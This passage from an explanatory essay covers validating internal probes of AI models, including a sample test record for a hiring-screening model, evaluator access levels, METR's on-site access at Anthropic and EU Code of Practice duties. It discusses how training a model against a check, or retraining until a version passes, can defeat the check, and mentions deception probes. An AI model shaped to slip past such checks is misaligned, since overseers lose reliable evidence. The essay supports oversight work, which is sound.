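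The method could save a team a lot of work in building a probe for a new model. The team would still need labelled cases from that model to validate the probe, because a failure like the one on GPT-OSS would otherwise look like a series of passes. The experiments mostly concern the quality or content of answers, so they're only weak evidence that a probe for deception would transfer.

### What to record with each check

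Whoever reruns a check next year needs to know exactly what the team tested. Here is a short record for the licence assertion, with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assertion | The model represents that the applicant holds a heavy-goods licence |
| Model version | Screening model 3.2, 16-bit weights, with the file's fingerprint and system prompt saved |
| Layer and token | Layer 20, last token before the decision |
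| Data | Probe training set 2; test set 4, with 300 applications and no CVs shared between the sets |
| Threshold | At least 0, fixed on 2 November 2026, a week before the test |
| Result | 291 of 300 reached the threshold (285 needed) |
| Control results | 9 of 300 copies without a licence reached it (15 allowed). Editing the licence direction turned 252 of 300 invitations into rejections (240 needed); a random edit turned 6 (15 allowed) |
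| Use in training | None |
| Expires | After any fine-tuning or a change to the system prompt or CV format, and no later than 9 May 2027. After quantization, rerun 100 saved cases |

The expiry date guards against gradual, unnoticed changes in the inputs. The team should also save the model's activations on a few hundred unrelated prompts, so that it can use Duan's repair after an update even if it no longer has the old model.

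The "Use in training" field exists because training a model against a check can destroy the check's value as evidence. A developer that uses one probe to filter training data or shape a reward should therefore reserve other checks, and the data behind them, for the final evaluation.

Simply retrying has a similar but milder effect. Suppose a team retrains a faulty model ten times without fixing the fault, and each version has a 20% chance of passing the check. If those chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one version will pass. The team should therefore record how many versions it tested before one passed.

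### Who can look inside a model

The haulage company can run all of these checks on a model whose weights it has downloaded, but usually not on one it rents through another company's interface. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe four levels of access:

- **Black-box:** the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the evaluator sees some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of different outputs.
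- **De facto white-box:** the evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly, but can't copy its weights.
- **White-box:** the evaluator has full access.

The licence probe needs only grey-box access, since it reads one layer at one token. The provider could run the probe itself and send back 600 scores, one for each application and each copy without a licence. The company would have to trust the provider to use the right model, but it could guard against made-up scores by mixing the applications and copies together without telling the provider which were which.

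The best-known case for deeper access is a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, including Apollo Research staff. Apollo's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarises the argument. Behavioural tests can give unreliable results, make it hard to understand a system in general, and offer little help in fixing the problems they find. Evaluators who can look inside the model can often find attacks more efficiently and suggest more targeted fixes. They can also give stronger assurance by showing that the model does the right thing for the right reason.

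The last of these is the most relevant here, but it depends on validation that many internal checks still lack. Tlaie and Farrell go further and suggest that inspecting a model's internals can reveal harmful capabilities "independent of deployment". That seems too strong, because an internal check also depends on trying the right inputs. Their argument for independent evaluators is more convincing, because developers have commercial reasons to prefer a good result and outside evaluators may bring different methods.

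Developers worry that someone with access to the weights could steal them, then publish or misuse them. Apollo Research takes this seriously but says evaluators could work in a secure room, or use privacy-preserving software that lets them run programs on the model's internals without copying them. Tlaie and Farrell add legal measures such as confidentiality agreements, and call on-site evaluation the "preferred but currently unfeasible" format.

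On-site work has become more feasible since then. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The companies gave METR access to internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. This is deeper access than ordinary customers get, but written reasoning is still output, so reading it doesn't check a model's internal state.

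In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information.

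Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR stated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier
review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although that review was based only on an internal report and its older terms let Anthropic veto publication.

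Both documents are relevant to how outsiders might report internal checks, though neither is about them. Evaluators with deeper access see more that a company wants to keep secret, so readers may have to take more on trust. Internal checks have an advantage here because a developer can publish the assertion, error rates and control results without publishing the probe or any activations. EconoTimes also quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A record like the one above would help make tests repeatable.

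### What laws and commitments ask for

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter concerns only a small number of companies. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use other ways to show that they comply with the Act.

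The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to an encyclopaedia entry of the same name, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption relies partly on similar benchmark performance, which is a weak basis for judging hidden faults.

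An outside evaluation can consist entirely of behavioural tests, so this requirement alone doesn't oblige anyone to check a model's internal state. Neither does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The Commission's enforcement powers could matter more. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, request access to models or order a recall. It could use those powers to check a model's internal state only if its access included the model's activations and it had people who could build and validate the readout.
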